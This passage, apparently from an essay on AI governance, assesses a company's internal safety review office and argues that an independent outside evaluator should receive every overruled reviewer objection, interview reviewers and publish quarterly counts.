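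This is a good office by the standards of late 2026. In the table, it is weakest on having an outside body that acts on reports, because nobody outside the company learns about the eight overruled objections. A new chief executive could overrule all 30 objections the following year without any outsider noticing.

Sending every overruled objection, unredacted, to an outside evaluator within two weeks would help most. The evaluator could talk to any of the 40 reviewers without the company's permission, publish the number of overruled objections every quarter and refer serious ones to the state. Eight cases a year are few enough to study carefully. The evaluator would need excellent security, and someone other than the company should choose it and pay it from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

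Protecting the reviewers' jobs alone would achieve less, because managers could keep the reviewers and ignore their advice, much as the Pentagon did with its lawyers in 2003. The evaluator would make both dismissals and ignored advice harder to hide. If it worked with several developers, it could also compare their standards and offer reviewers other jobs.

Suppose a new head takes over and the number of objections falls from 30 a year to five. The company's models may have become safer, or reviewers may have learned that objecting is unwelcome. If a quarter of the office leaves each year, the evaluator can ask ten departing reviewers which explanation is right, and they will have less to lose by answering than the colleagues who stay.
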